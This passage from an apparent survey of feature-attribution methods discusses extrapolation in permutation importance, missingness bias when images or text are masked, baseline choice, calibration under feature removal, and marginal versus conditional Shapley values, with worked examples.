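Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation and got a different result for the neural network. At a correlation of 0.9, the importances of $x_1$ and $x_2$ rose only in the random forest. In the linear regression and the neural network, they stayed close to their values for independent features. The network's mean squared error on new data was about 0.01, which is the variance of the noise, so it had learned the linear formula almost perfectly. The forest's error was 0.12. The two groups trained their networks in different software, one in R and the other in MATLAB, with different default training procedures. It seems that a neural network may extrapolate well or badly on the same problem, depending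 on how its training turned out.

Hooker and Mentch hold that problems require both correlated features and a flexible model. Their simulation supports this, as long as "flexible" includes some models that statisticians would consider quite simple. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted three models to the Boston housing data, which have 506 entries and 13 features. A linear regression with an added term for the product of each pair of features explained about 92% of the variance in unseen prices, compared with 85% for the neural network and 80% for the random forest.

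Yet this regression extrapolated worst. Shuffling the column for large residential lots raised its mean squared error by about 220 (in squared thousands of dollars). The variance of the prices is 84, so always predicting the average price would have given a much smaller error on the shuffled rows. When the replacement values stayed close to the data, the error rose by 0.72.

The Shapley values for the same regression were even stranger. For House 63, the price was 8.8 thousand dollars and the prediction 6.0, but the property tax rate received an attribution of 448. The attributions for this house sum to only about −17, the prediction minus the average, so other features must have had very large negative attributions. Borgonovo and colleagues computed the attribution of 448 from predictions that included one of −1000, a price of minus one million dollars.

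The function at the start of the section suggests how a model can be accurate on real rows and make absurd predictions elsewhere. Products of correlated features are themselves strongly correlated, so a regression can give them large coefficients of opposite sign whose effects nearly cancel on real rows. When one value changes by itself, the effects no longer cancel. Borgonovo and colleagues do not trace the error to particular coefficients, but their results are consistent with this explanation. A forest can't fail this way because it averages training outcomes, so it never predicts a price outside the observed range. It was the least affected of the three models in the Boston data, although it had been the worst in the simulation.

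### Separating extrapolation from shared information

Extrapolation is harder to identify from importance scores alone than from a plainly wrong prediction, such as minus a million dollars. In the Boston neural network, the importance of highway access was about four times as large under permutation as when replacement values stayed close to the data. Some of that gap would remain even with a perfect model. Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that under the true ten-feature formula, with a correlation of 0.9, the importance of $x_1$ is 0.167 with free shuffling but only 0.033 if the replacement values respect the correlation. The difference arises because $x_2$ largely determines $x_1$, so a realistic replacement for $x_1$ stays close to the original value. Model error plays no part, since the true formula makes no mistakes.

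The same caution applies to Hooker and Mentch's test of random forests on a real dataset of hourly rentals in a bicycle-sharing scheme. Temperature was among the important features when they shuffled its column and kept the forest as it was, but became quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled column. They warn that an analyst who kept only the top features under the ordinary method, shuffling without retraining, might have selected temperature and discarded the year, possibly to the detriment of later analysis. Extrapolation may explain part of the disagreement, but so may the new forest's ability to rely on the season or the month instead. The simulation is stronger evidence because the contribution of each explanation cannot be determined from the real data.

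### Masked photographs

Image methods usually replace a region with a fixed colour, and the resulting errors tend towards labels that could describe the altered image. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a standard image classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a flatworm. When black squares cover parts of the photograph, the classifier's answers include "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares are black. Jain and colleagues use the term missingness bias for shifts like this, where the output depends on the marks left by removal instead of on the part of the image that is still visible.

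The classifier was a ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network. Such networks slide small filters across a complete grid of pixels, so every position needs a value. Jain and colleagues compared the ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. ViT-S cuts the photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a token, a vector that also records the patch's position. The number of tokens can vary in the later stages of a transformer, so one can remove a patch by dropping its token, without a replacement value.

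The experiments used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. Jain and colleagues removed patches in random order, or starting with the most or the least salient parts of the image, and measured three things:

- **The spread of predictions over classes.** On complete photographs both models spread their predictions roughly evenly. With half the patches black, the ResNet's predictions shifted heavily towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The transformer's remained evenly spread.
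- **The share of predictions that changed.** The ResNet changed its answers rapidly even when the least salient patches went first, whereas the transformer kept most of its original answers after losing large parts of the image.
- **The relevance of the new answers.** When a prediction changed, a score based on WordNet, a database of word meanings, measured how closely related the new class was to the old one. By the time 25% of the image was black, the ResNet's new answers had largely lost any connection with the original. The transformer still gave related classes, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm.

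The ResNet probably still had the information it needed, since the transformer could classify the photographs from the same remaining patches. A lack of information also wouldn't explain why the ResNet classified so many different objects as crossword puzzles.

Jain and colleagues obtained similar results when, instead of black, they used the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel. Several other convolutional networks behaved in the same way, including a ResNet trained to resist adversarial attacks. Removing irregular regions that follow the contours of the image had a similar effect to removing squares. Very large patches reduced the bias, as did blurring, although Jain and colleagues could still roughly make out the class of an image that was blurred all over.

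Both the architecture and the method of removal affect the bias. When black squares replaced the dropped tokens, the transformer showed more bias than when the tokens were dropped, but still much less than the ResNet. A photograph with half its tokens missing is also unfamiliar to a transformer trained on complete photographs, but dropped tokens leave no edges or grid. The transformer's predictions stayed stable, which suggests that an unfamiliar input does little damage if it contains nothing that resembles evidence for a class.

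The bias also affects questions that a user might ask. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked which other objects the models still detected. They left alone any area that overlapped with another labelled object. The ResNet's predictions about those other objects were more likely to change than the transformer's. If a user tested whether a person's presence influences the detection of a bicycle, the result would partly reflect the black rectangle.

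Jain and colleagues then used LIME to explain the same ResNet predictions with eight replacement colours and compared the lists of highest-ranked patches for every pair of colours. The lists agreed hardly more than random lists would. The transformer's lists agreed perfectly, but only because dropping tokens involves no colour, so their agreement is not evidence that they were right.

A second, more informative test removes the patches that an explanation ranks highest and counts how many predictions change. For the transformer, removing the patches ranked highest by its own LIME explanations changed the most predictions. Explanations from a second transformer with a different random start came next, and those from the ResNet or a random ranking had little effect. For the ResNet, removing random patches changed predictions about as fast as removing the patches LIME ranked highest. This could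 mean that LIME's ranking was uninformative, or that the test itself was, since it also blacks out patches. After Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet on images with half the patches black, the test could distinguish its explanations from random ones, so the bias had been masking a difference between them.

The shape of a mask may reveal the class, as *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) shows. If an analyst cuts a bird out of a photograph along its contour, the hole is shaped like a bird. A classifier that still predicts "bird" may be relying on the silhouette, while the analyst concludes that it relies on the background. A stable prediction after masking therefore doesn't guarantee that the mask had no influence. The paper also proposes a way to apply the mask inside a convolutional network, which reduces the bias from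 masking without requiring a switch to a transformer.

### A measure of missingness bias

The shift towards a few classes can be expressed as a single number. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, compare how often a model predicts each class on complete inputs and on ablated ones, that is, inputs from which a program has removed features at random. If $p_c$ is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of ablated inputs, the missingness bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

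$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares are the same and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model predicts each of four classes for 25% of complete inputs. If removal raises one class to 70% and lowers the others to 10% each, the divergence is 0.45 with natural logarithms. If the model assigns every ablated input to one class, the divergence is 1.39.

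For the ImageNet experiments, Jain and colleagues reported the entropy of the predicted classes, which measures how evenly they are spread. The two measures are closely related. When predictions on complete inputs are spread evenly over $K$ classes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \log K - H(q),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy on ablated inputs, so a fall in entropy is an equal rise in the divergence. The divergence is more general because it also works when the classes are unevenly common to begin with, as in most medical data.

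Because the measure uses only totals, it can miss large errors. If removing features made a model label every cat a dog and every dog a cat, and the two were equally common, the divergence would be zero although every prediction was wrong. The divergence can also increase when predictions change for good reason. If a program removes the tumour from a scan, the model should classify the scan as healthy, so doing this often will raise the share of healthy predictions even in an unbiased model. The divergence is therefore easier to interpret alongside the predictions for individual inputs, or when the removed features are known to be irrelevant.

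### A brain tumour classified as healthy

Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on magnetic resonance images of the brain, and it correctly classified one scan as showing a tumour. When they replaced irrelevant patches of the scan with black pixels and left the tumour visible, the prediction changed to "healthy".

Over many scans, the model's predictions moved towards "healthy" as more patches turned black, even when Sridhar and colleagues avoided the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be. Hiding the tumour therefore cannot explain the whole shift. A bias towards "healthy" is about the worst kind for a doctor who uses an explanation to check a diagnosis.

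The model was a transformer, but Sridhar and colleagues used black patches instead of dropping tokens. This may explain why their result differs from the good performance of transformers on ImageNet, where experiments had already found more bias with black patches. The content of the images may also matter, since black is common in brain scans and some patches are black from the start. Perhaps the classifier had learned that an image with few bright structures is usually a healthy one. Sridhar and colleagues note that medical images tend to vary less than ImageNet photographs, but that nobody knows how the variety of the data and the type of model together affect the bias.

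Missingness bias could enter an explanation through patches that contain nothing relevant. If covering an empty patch near the edge of a scan makes the model less confident of a tumour, LIME counts that patch as evidence for the tumour. In selected examples, Sridhar and colleagues found that LIME gave less importance to patches along the border after they had corrected the model's outputs for this bias. That would be expected if some of the earlier importance had come from the black squares, but a few chosen scans can only illustrate the effect.

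The amount of damage also depends on the explanation method. Sridhar and colleagues report that the severity of the bias is strongly related to the share of features removed. Occlusion removes little of the image in any one run, whereas LIME removes about half if it keeps and removes regions equally often. A Shapley calculation gives the same total weight to each subset size, from no features to all but one, so half of the weight falls on subsets that are missing most of the image. For those subsets, the model's output may have little to do with the part of the image that remains.

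### Tables and language models

Models for tables can have missingness bias too, and built-in support for missing values doesn't always fix it. XGBoost, a popular program for building ensembles of decision trees, accepts rows with empty entries, so a feature can be removed by leaving its entry empty instead of filling it with the mean. On two medical datasets, one on breast cancer and one on fetal heart recordings, Sridhar and colleagues found that using this support could make the bias worse. A likely reason is that XGBoost learns from the training data which branch of a tree a row with a missing value should follow, and it can't learn this if the training data have no gaps.

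For text, Sridhar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model from Meta, on two collections of multiple-choice medical questions. They replaced up to 90% of the words in a question with the made-up word "UNKWORDS". The classes are the answer options, so the measure reflects changes in how often the model chooses each one. The model showed missingness bias on these questions, and a linear correction of its outputs reduced the bias.

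They also examined OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on selected questions, including one that asks the model to choose among four drugs. After the correction, LIME gave more importance to "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of poisoning by one of the drugs, and less to "suprapubic", which only describes where the patient feels pain. The new attributions are more medically plausible, but the model may not have relied on the medically relevant words. Sridhar and colleagues call for validation by medical experts and further tests of whether the explanations are faithful to the model.

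It is unclear whether newer language models behave better. Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o-mini both date from 2024, and Sridhar and colleagues did not compare successive generations of models. A larger and more varied body of training text presumably contains more damaged and incomplete sentences, which might make a model more robust to missing words. But a more capable model might also infer more from the placeholder, for instance that the question is a test or that somebody has censored the document. A fair comparison would test older and newer models on the same questions with the same words removed, and check the individual answers as well as the overall shares.

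## Why the resulting attributions are hard to interpret

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 95% chance of showing a dog, and a grey square over the animal's head lowers this to 40%. The natural reading is that the head supplied much of the evidence for "dog". But the grey square is unfamiliar to the classifier, and it might have lowered the output over a patch of grass too. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that when a model does worse after removal, lost information and a shift in the input distribution are both possible causes, and that the drop alone doesn't show which one is at work. (The first author is Sara Hooker, not the Giles Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.)

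Their evidence comes from a ResNet-50 that classifies 76.68% of complete ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, so a lack of information can explain only a small part of the original network's drop in accuracy. The comparison isn't perfect, since the new networks may use the remaining pixels in ways that the original network never learned.

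Hase and colleagues object that, for a single trained model, the cause is unambiguous. Only the replaced features changed, so replacing them caused the change in output. Asking what the output would have been if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training data, such as one of the retrained networks.

The objection is right about the cause, but replacement both removes an old value and inserts a new one. An analyst can remove the same value each time and vary what replaces it, without changing the model. Jain and colleagues did this when they compared dropped tokens with black squares in a vision transformer. They found more bias with the squares, so some of the squares' effect must have come from the black pixels. The only part of the ambiguity argument that remains is doubt about what the change in output means, and Hase and colleagues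 build a stronger argument on it.

### Social misalignment

The term "social misalignment" comes from Jacovi and Goldberg, who introduced it for classifiers that first select part of a text and then predict from the selection. In their sense, an explanation is misaligned if, for instance, people take it to be the information behind a decision when a program selected that information after making the decision. Applied to importance scores, the argument of Hase and colleagues runs as follows:

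1. People expect a score to reflect how the model has learned to interpret a feature as evidence for or against a decision.
2. The score depends on the model's output at a counterfactual input, which is usually unlike the training data.
3. The model had no data to learn from there, so its output depends heavily on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and on design choices such as the strength of regularisation.
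4. The score therefore conveys something about the seed and the design, while people take it to convey what the model learned from data.

The earlier dataset in which two features and the outcome are equal in every row is enough to check the third step. Fit $f(x_1, x_2) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ to it by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the error. The nudge to each weight is proportional to the error times that weight's feature. Since the two features are equal, both weights always move by the same amount. Training brings their sum to 1, but their difference stays at whatever value the random initialisation gave it. Calling this difference $\delta$, the output at the unrealistic input $(0.9, 0.1)$ is

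$$f(0.9, 0.1) = 0.5\,(w_1 + w_2) + 0.4\,(w_1 - w_2) = 0.5 + 0.4\,\delta.$$

Weight decay, a common form of regularisation that pulls every weight towards zero, gradually removes the difference. Weak decay hardly affects the sum.

| Training | Final weights | Output at (0.9, 0.1) | Attributions at (0.9, 0.9), baseline of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| initial difference 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0 |
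| initial difference −1 | 0 and 1 | 0.1 | 0 and 0.9 |
| weak weight decay | about 0.5 each | about 0.5 | about 0.45 each |

All three models were trained on the same data and make practically the same predictions on real rows, so the greater reliance on $x_1$ in the first row does not come from the data.

Hase and colleagues illustrate the argument with the sentiment model for single words, whose counterfactual input is always a lone mask token. The model is BERT, a language model from Google, and the fine-tuning data are a dictionary of words with their sentiments. The score of every word is

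$$f(\text{word}) - f(\text{mask}),$$

where $f$ is the probability of positive sentiment. To put invented numbers on it, suppose two fine-tuning runs with different seeds give the same output for every word in the dictionary, including 0.95 for "superb" and 0.80 for "decent". The first model gives the mask 0.50 and the second gives it 0.90. "Superb" then scores 0.45 in one model and 0.05 in the other. "Decent" scores 0.30 and −0.10, so it counts as evidence for positive sentiment in the first model and against it in the second, although the models treat the word identically.

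The scores for "superb" and "decent" can still be compared here, because every score contains the same unlearned number, which cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The gap between the two words is 0.15 in both models. In a longer text, the mask appears among different words each time, so the scores have no common constant to cancel.

The output for the mask also depends partly on how the model was trained. BERT was originally trained largely to guess masked words, so the token appeared often in training, though not as something with a sentiment. If nine tenths of the dictionary were positive, fine-tuning might also teach the model to lean positive on anything it didn't recognise. Hase and colleagues' claim that the output is "largely determined" by the design and the training settings is plausible, but the example is a thought experiment and they don't quantify the effect.

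Hase and colleagues have experimental evidence that how a model handles altered inputs matters a great deal. They trained ten BERT models on BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and ten more whose training included passages with most of the words missing. The best model of each kind had similar accuracy on complete passages (74.2% and 73.8%). They then searched at random for the words whose removal would lower a model's confidence most. Removing the words they found lowered confidence by an average of 56 percentage points in the ordinary models and 32 in the others. They explain that words whose removal sends confidence to an extreme are easier to find when the resulting input is out-of-distribution.

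This result supports the first half of the third step better than the second. It shows that models with similar performance on ordinary inputs can produce very different outputs on altered ones. It does not establish how much these outputs differ from seed to seed, because the reported confidence intervals combine variation between seeds with variation between passages. The extra training may also have changed how the models process complete passages.

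### Does the argument need people to expect this?

Hase and colleagues offer the first step as a suggestion. By "people" they mean a typical person who has heard the standard description of the scores as identifying features "important" to a decision, and they acknowledge that different groups will interpret the scores differently. They cite no survey of what readers of importance scores believe. In an appendix they argue that if someone prefers explanations to reflect what a model has learned from the data rather than its design and random seed, that person has reason to want familiar counterfactual inputs. This conditional version requires only a reader with that preference, but a survey would be needed to say how many readers are misled.

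It is harder to separate what a model learned from what it owes to its design and seed. Everything a network learns depends on its architecture and initial weights, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that seeds affect predictions on familiar inputs too. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant whom the same model trained with another seed would have accepted. The seed influenced a real decision, so a faithful explanation of that decision should include its influence. The objection to seeds is strongest when they affect the explanation only through inputs that no applicant submitted. The size of that effect depends on how unrealistic the inputs are, so social misalignment is a matter of degree.

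The argument largely fails for a user who wants to know how the model treats odd inputs. For example, an engineer may know that a broken temperature sensor in her plant reports zero, and ask how much the model's output would change if the sensor failed. The difference between the model's output for the current readings and its output with that one reading set to zero answers her question exactly. The output with the zero reading may depend on the random seed, but it is still the output the plant would get.

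She needs the right replacement value, however. If the program used the sensor's mean reading, her score would describe a fault that doesn't occur. A Shapley value would also be a poor measure for her purpose, even with zeros, because it averages over inputs in which many other sensors have also failed. An unusual input is informative when it represents the case the user has in mind, but most explanation software chooses inputs without prompting the user to specify that case.

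### Attributions that change with the baseline

Attributions can change with the baseline even if the model is right about every altered input, as the product of two features showed, so a large change does not prove that extrapolation is the cause. The same can happen when the kind of replacement changes. Suppose the true relationship is $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$, the model has learned it exactly, and the input is $(1, 5)$. Replacing a value with zero lowers the output by 3 for $x_1$ and by 5 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ ranks as more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by 1.5 on average for $x_1$ and by 0.5 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ ranks as more important. Both rankings are right, because the first measures what each value contributes compared with zero and the second measures how sensitive the output is to a disturbance of fixed size.

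In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for linear models. They consider tests that score an explanation by replacing the features it ranks highest. Occlusion and integrated gradients are among the methods that score best when the replacement value is zero, but methods that use only the model's gradient score best when the test adds uniform noise. Disagreement between baselines therefore does not prove that a model behaves erratically away from its training data.

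For photographs, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, compare several baselines for integrated gradients on an image classifier called Inception V4. Each baseline carries its own assumption about what it means for a pixel to be missing:

- A black baseline has the same blind spot as it had for handwritten digits, so the black parts of a killer whale get no attribution.
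- A blurred copy of the photograph differs little from the original where neighbouring pixels are alike, so the attributions favour fine detail.
- The valid image that is furthest from the photograph avoids the blind spot for black pixels. But it contains a lot of information about the original, so it hardly represents the absence of information.

With a baseline of zeros, a fatal blood sugar level of zero would get no attribution, even if the model has correctly learned that very low levels are dangerous.

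Besides these differences between questions, one of the plots by Sturmfels and colleagues points to extrapolation. As the image brightens from black, the network's output levels off early, as it does for the photograph in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, so most of the attribution comes from very dark images. The resulting map of important pixels mostly reflects how the network responds to those dark images. This may or may not resemble its response to the normal photograph, and the map looks equally convincing either way.

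Results on tabular data are similarly mixed. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, tested six kinds of baseline with four attribution methods, including KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, on five datasets. For each combination, they replaced the features with the highest attributions with random noise and measured how far the model's performance fell, taking a steeper fall as a sign of a better baseline.

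No baseline was best in every case. Averages over training rows and noisy versions of the input generally did well, as did constant and blurred baselines. Values drawn uniformly from each feature's range and the observation furthest from the input did badly, often little or no better than a random control. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform draws may lie outside the data, and that a baseline works better the more closely it follows the data distribution. They note that uniform baselines had done well on images.

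Their explanation is reasonable but hard to confirm from this experiment. The furthest observation is by definition a real row, though possibly an outlier, so its poor result may have more to do with the oddity of comparing a person with the one least like them. The constant baseline's good result is also less surprising than it looks, because Haug and colleagues had rescaled the continuous features to have a mean of zero. If the constant was zero, as in their standard example, it was the average of those features. The test itself also adds noise to the model's input, and they warn that it ignores interactions between features.

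Holding the baseline fixed and retraining the model with different seeds would isolate extrapolation more cleanly. The attributions would then answer the same question each time, so if they changed while the retrained models still agreed on real rows, the change would have to come from the models' behaviour at the altered inputs. In the two-weight model above, a new initialisation moved the entire attribution from $x_1$ to $x_2$ with the same baseline. Changing only the baseline, as Haug and colleagues did, doesn't separate the effect of extrapolation from the effect of asking a different question.

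Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, and they recommend that studies report the assumptions behind their attributions, such as the baseline and the value function. Reporting these assumptions would resolve many disagreements between people who have unknowingly asked different questions. It wouldn't help much with extrapolation, because a reader who knows that the baseline was a black image still doesn't know what the network does with dark photographs.

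### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. This can be measured on altered inputs without assuming anything about what people expect. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, find that classifiers often become miscalibrated when features are replaced.

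They also prove a result that gives the ambiguity argument an exact form for a single fixed model. It concerns importance over a whole dataset, with cross-entropy as the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Write $f_S$ for the model's output when only the features in $S$ keep their values, and $Y$ for the correct class. It follows from their theorem that removing the other features raises the average loss by

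$$\big[I(f;Y) - I(f_S;Y)\big] + \big[CE(f_S) - CE(f)\big].$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the output reduces uncertainty about the correct class. $CE$ is the calibration error, the average KL divergence between the true class frequencies and the output probabilities. The first bracket is the lost information and the second is the added miscalibration.

Suppose two classes are equally common, and on complete inputs a model is right 90% of the time and has 90% confidence in each answer. When an analyst replaces one feature, both figures fall to 70%. The log loss rises by 0.29, all of it due to lost information. When the analyst replaces a different feature instead, the model is still right 90% of the time, but its confidence rises to 99.8%. The log loss rises by 0.30, even though no information is lost. The two features get almost equal importance scores, although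 one helped the model predict the class and the other only kept it from being overconfident.

This only partly separates the two causes. The first bracket measures information in the model's output, and the output can lose information that is still present in the input. When a ResNet labels half-black photographs as crossword puzzles, its outputs contain little information about objects that are still plainly visible. An unfamiliar input can therefore increase both brackets.

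Decker and colleagues measured the calibration error of models when some of their input features were replaced. They tested two kinds of neural network on four tabular datasets, using mean values as replacements, and four image classifiers, using zeros or blurring. They varied the share of features replaced and recorded each model's largest error. These errors ranged from 0.012 to 0.863 for the tabular models and from 0.037 to 0.418 for the image classifiers. For comparison, the model above that is right 90% of the time at 99.8% confidence has an error of 0.30.

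Good calibration on ordinary inputs does not prevent this. The standard remedy, temperature scaling, divides the scores $z_k$ from which a classifier computes its probabilities by a constant $T$:

$$f(x;T)_k = \frac{\exp(z_k(x)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j(x)/T)}.$$

A larger $T$ makes the model less confident. When $T$ was fitted to complete photographs and zeros replaced the missing pixels, the largest error of a ResNet-50 fell from 0.418 to 0.181, but that of a vision transformer rose from 0.262 to 0.306. Decker, Tresp and Buettner had found earlier, in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), that the error tends to grow with the share of pixels replaced by zeros. The ResNet-50 in the later experiments was an exception, because its confidence was least reliable when few pixels were missing.

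The ReCalX correction uses a few hundred validation examples to fit a separate temperature for each range of the share of features replaced. It reduced the largest error by 80–97% for the image classifiers and by 7–92% for the tabular networks. The importance rankings also seemed to improve. On an electricity-price dataset, removing the three features ranked highest by the corrected model and retraining raised the loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the uncorrected model's ranking.

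For the explanation of a single prediction the theory has much less to offer. Decker and colleagues prove that, with probability $1-\delta$, the mean squared difference between the actual attributions and those from a perfectly calibrated model is at most

$$2\,CE_{\max} + \sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)},$$

where $CE_{\max}$ is the largest calibration error over all subsets of features. At 95% probability the second term is about 4.9, even if the calibration error is zero. A Shapley value for a predicted probability always lies between −1 and 1, so the squared difference between two of them can never exceed 4. The bound is true, but at this level it rules nothing out. The case for correcting individual explanations has to rest on experiments.

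Calibration also assumes a particular purpose for the score. Decker and colleagues give an altered input the label of the original, so a photograph of a dog with most pixels missing still counts as a dog. The ideal output is then the probability of "dog" given the remaining pixels. This suits a reader who wants to know which features carry information about the label. The engineer with the broken sensor would want the uncorrected output, because the plant runs on the uncorrected model.

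Temperature scaling can't correct a wrong prediction either, because it doesn't change how the model ranks the classes. Sridhar and colleagues found that black patches over irrelevant parts of a brain scan can turn the prediction from "tumour" to "healthy". After scaling, the model would still predict "healthy", perhaps with less confidence.

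## Whether explanations should query unrealistic inputs

Researchers disagree about whether a feature's score should depend on the model's output at unrealistic inputs. An engineer with a broken sensor wants the output at an input that may never have occurred, but a doctor who wants to know which symptoms point to a disease probably doesn't. Explanation software often gives them both the same kind of score. For Shapley values, the disagreement is about the value function.

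The marginal value function fills the gap with values from other rows, whatever the kept features are:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

where $x_S$ stands for the kept values of the input and $X_{\bar S}$ for the removed features of a randomly chosen row. The conditional value function averages only over rows that share the kept values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

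The marginal and conditional functions can differ only if the kept and removed features depend on each other. In that case, only the marginal function requires running the model on inputs that combine feature values from different data points. The conditional distribution is hard to estimate, but the dispute over which function to use would remain even if both were easy to compute.

When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, they defined it with the conditional function but computed the marginal one as an approximation, which is exact when features are independent. For correlated features, the software therefore computed a different quantity from the one the theory defined.

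### Two features that are always equal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the software was right and the theory wrong. Their main example has two features that are both 0 in half of the rows and both 1 in the other half. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. At the input $(1, 1)$, the value functions are:

| Features kept | Marginal value | Conditional value |
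|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when $x_2$ is kept and $x_1$ is removed. The marginal function then takes $x_1$ from a random row, so half the time it runs the model on $(0, 1)$, which never occurs in the data. Its average output is 1/2. The conditional function uses only rows where $x_2$ is 1, and $x_1$ is also 1 in all of those rows, so the output is 1.

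With the marginal function, $x_1$ adds 1/2 whether it arrives first or second, and $x_2$ never adds anything, so the Shapley values are 1/2 and 0. With the conditional function, whichever feature arrives first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/4, even though the model does not use $x_2$.

Giving $x_2$ a non-zero attribution, even though the model ignores it, is consistent with the rule that a player who never changes the outcome gets nothing. The rule applies to the value function, not to the model, and $x_2$ changes the conditional value function because learning that $x_2$ is 1 reveals that $x_1$ is 1. Janzing and colleagues accept that the Shapley axioms hold in this sense, but they object that a user cares about the model, and that a non-zero attribution no longer implies that the model depends on the feature.

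### The causal defence

Their argument for the marginal function distinguishes the properties of a real object from the numbers a program receives. An applicant's income and postcode are related because richer people tend to live in more expensive areas, but a user of a scoring program can change the income field without changing the postcode field.

To find out what the income entry does to the score, one should therefore set it and leave the other entries alone. Comparing the average score of high-income applicants with the overall average would not do, since the difference would include the effect of their postcodes. Judea Pearl's notation for causal inference writes $do(X_S = x_S)$ for setting variables from outside, as opposed to observing that they have certain values. Setting some of a program's inputs has no effect on the others, so the others keep their usual joint distribution,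 and

$$E\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

where $Y$ is the program's output. The right-hand side is the marginal value function, which explains why people also call it interventional.

The argument assumes only that a program's inputs determine its output, so it requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world. Janzing and colleagues credit the underlying idea to 2016 work by Datta, Sen and Zick.

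Their experiments are less convincing than their argument. They used linear functions with known coefficients $\alpha_j$ and treated $\alpha_j(x_j - E[X_j])$ as the correct attribution for feature $j$. On simulated normal data, and on features from smartphone motion recordings, marginal Shapley values came closer to this target than conditional ones. But for a linear function, the marginal Shapley value equals $\alpha_j(x_j - E[X_j])$ by algebra, so their choice of target already assumed that the marginal values were correct.

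The causal defence shows that $(0, 1)$ is a legitimate input to try, but not that the model's output there will be informative. The formula $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ determines the output at $(0, 1)$. A trained network also has a definite output there, but that output may depend more on the random seed than on the data.

### Models that agree on all real data

Suppose the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$ instead. Since the features are equal in every row, the new model gives the same output as the old one for every real input. The Shapley values at $(1, 1)$ are now:

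| Model | Marginal values of $x_1$, $x_2$ | Conditional values of $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f = x_1$ | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| $f = x_2$ | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Defenders of the marginal function will say that the values should swap, because the two programs use different fields. Frye and colleagues disagree. No real case could reveal a difference between these models, yet their marginal explanations are opposites. Conditional values depend only on the data and a model's outputs on it, so they are always the same for two models that agree on the data. According to Frye and colleagues, these values represent a model's dependence on the information in a feature rather than on the feature's place in a formula.

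This matters most for sensitive features. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict income from census records, and compared it with a second network that made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The second network's marginal attribution for sex averaged zero over the dataset, although the two networks had similar conditional attributions. More generally, a developer can design a model so that its marginal explanations don't show its reliance on a feature.

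The zero is evidence only about what happens when the entry for sex changes and everything else stays the same, so an auditor would be wrong to conclude from it that men and women get equal treatment. But the conditional attribution can mislead too. If a bank's model uses income alone, and income is correlated with sex, sex will generally get a non-zero conditional attribution. The auditor can't tell from that number whether income is standing in for sex or is a legitimate criterion that happens to differ between men and women.

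### Agreement with retrained models

The conditional function has a further property that makes it attractive for studying data. Suppose the model outputs the true probability $p(y \mid x)$ of a label $y$. Averaging this probability over the unknown features, given the known ones, gives

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = p(y \mid x_S),$$

which is the output of a perfect model that has only the features in $S$. So for a very good model, conditional Shapley values describe how well the features predict the label, and the particular model hardly matters.

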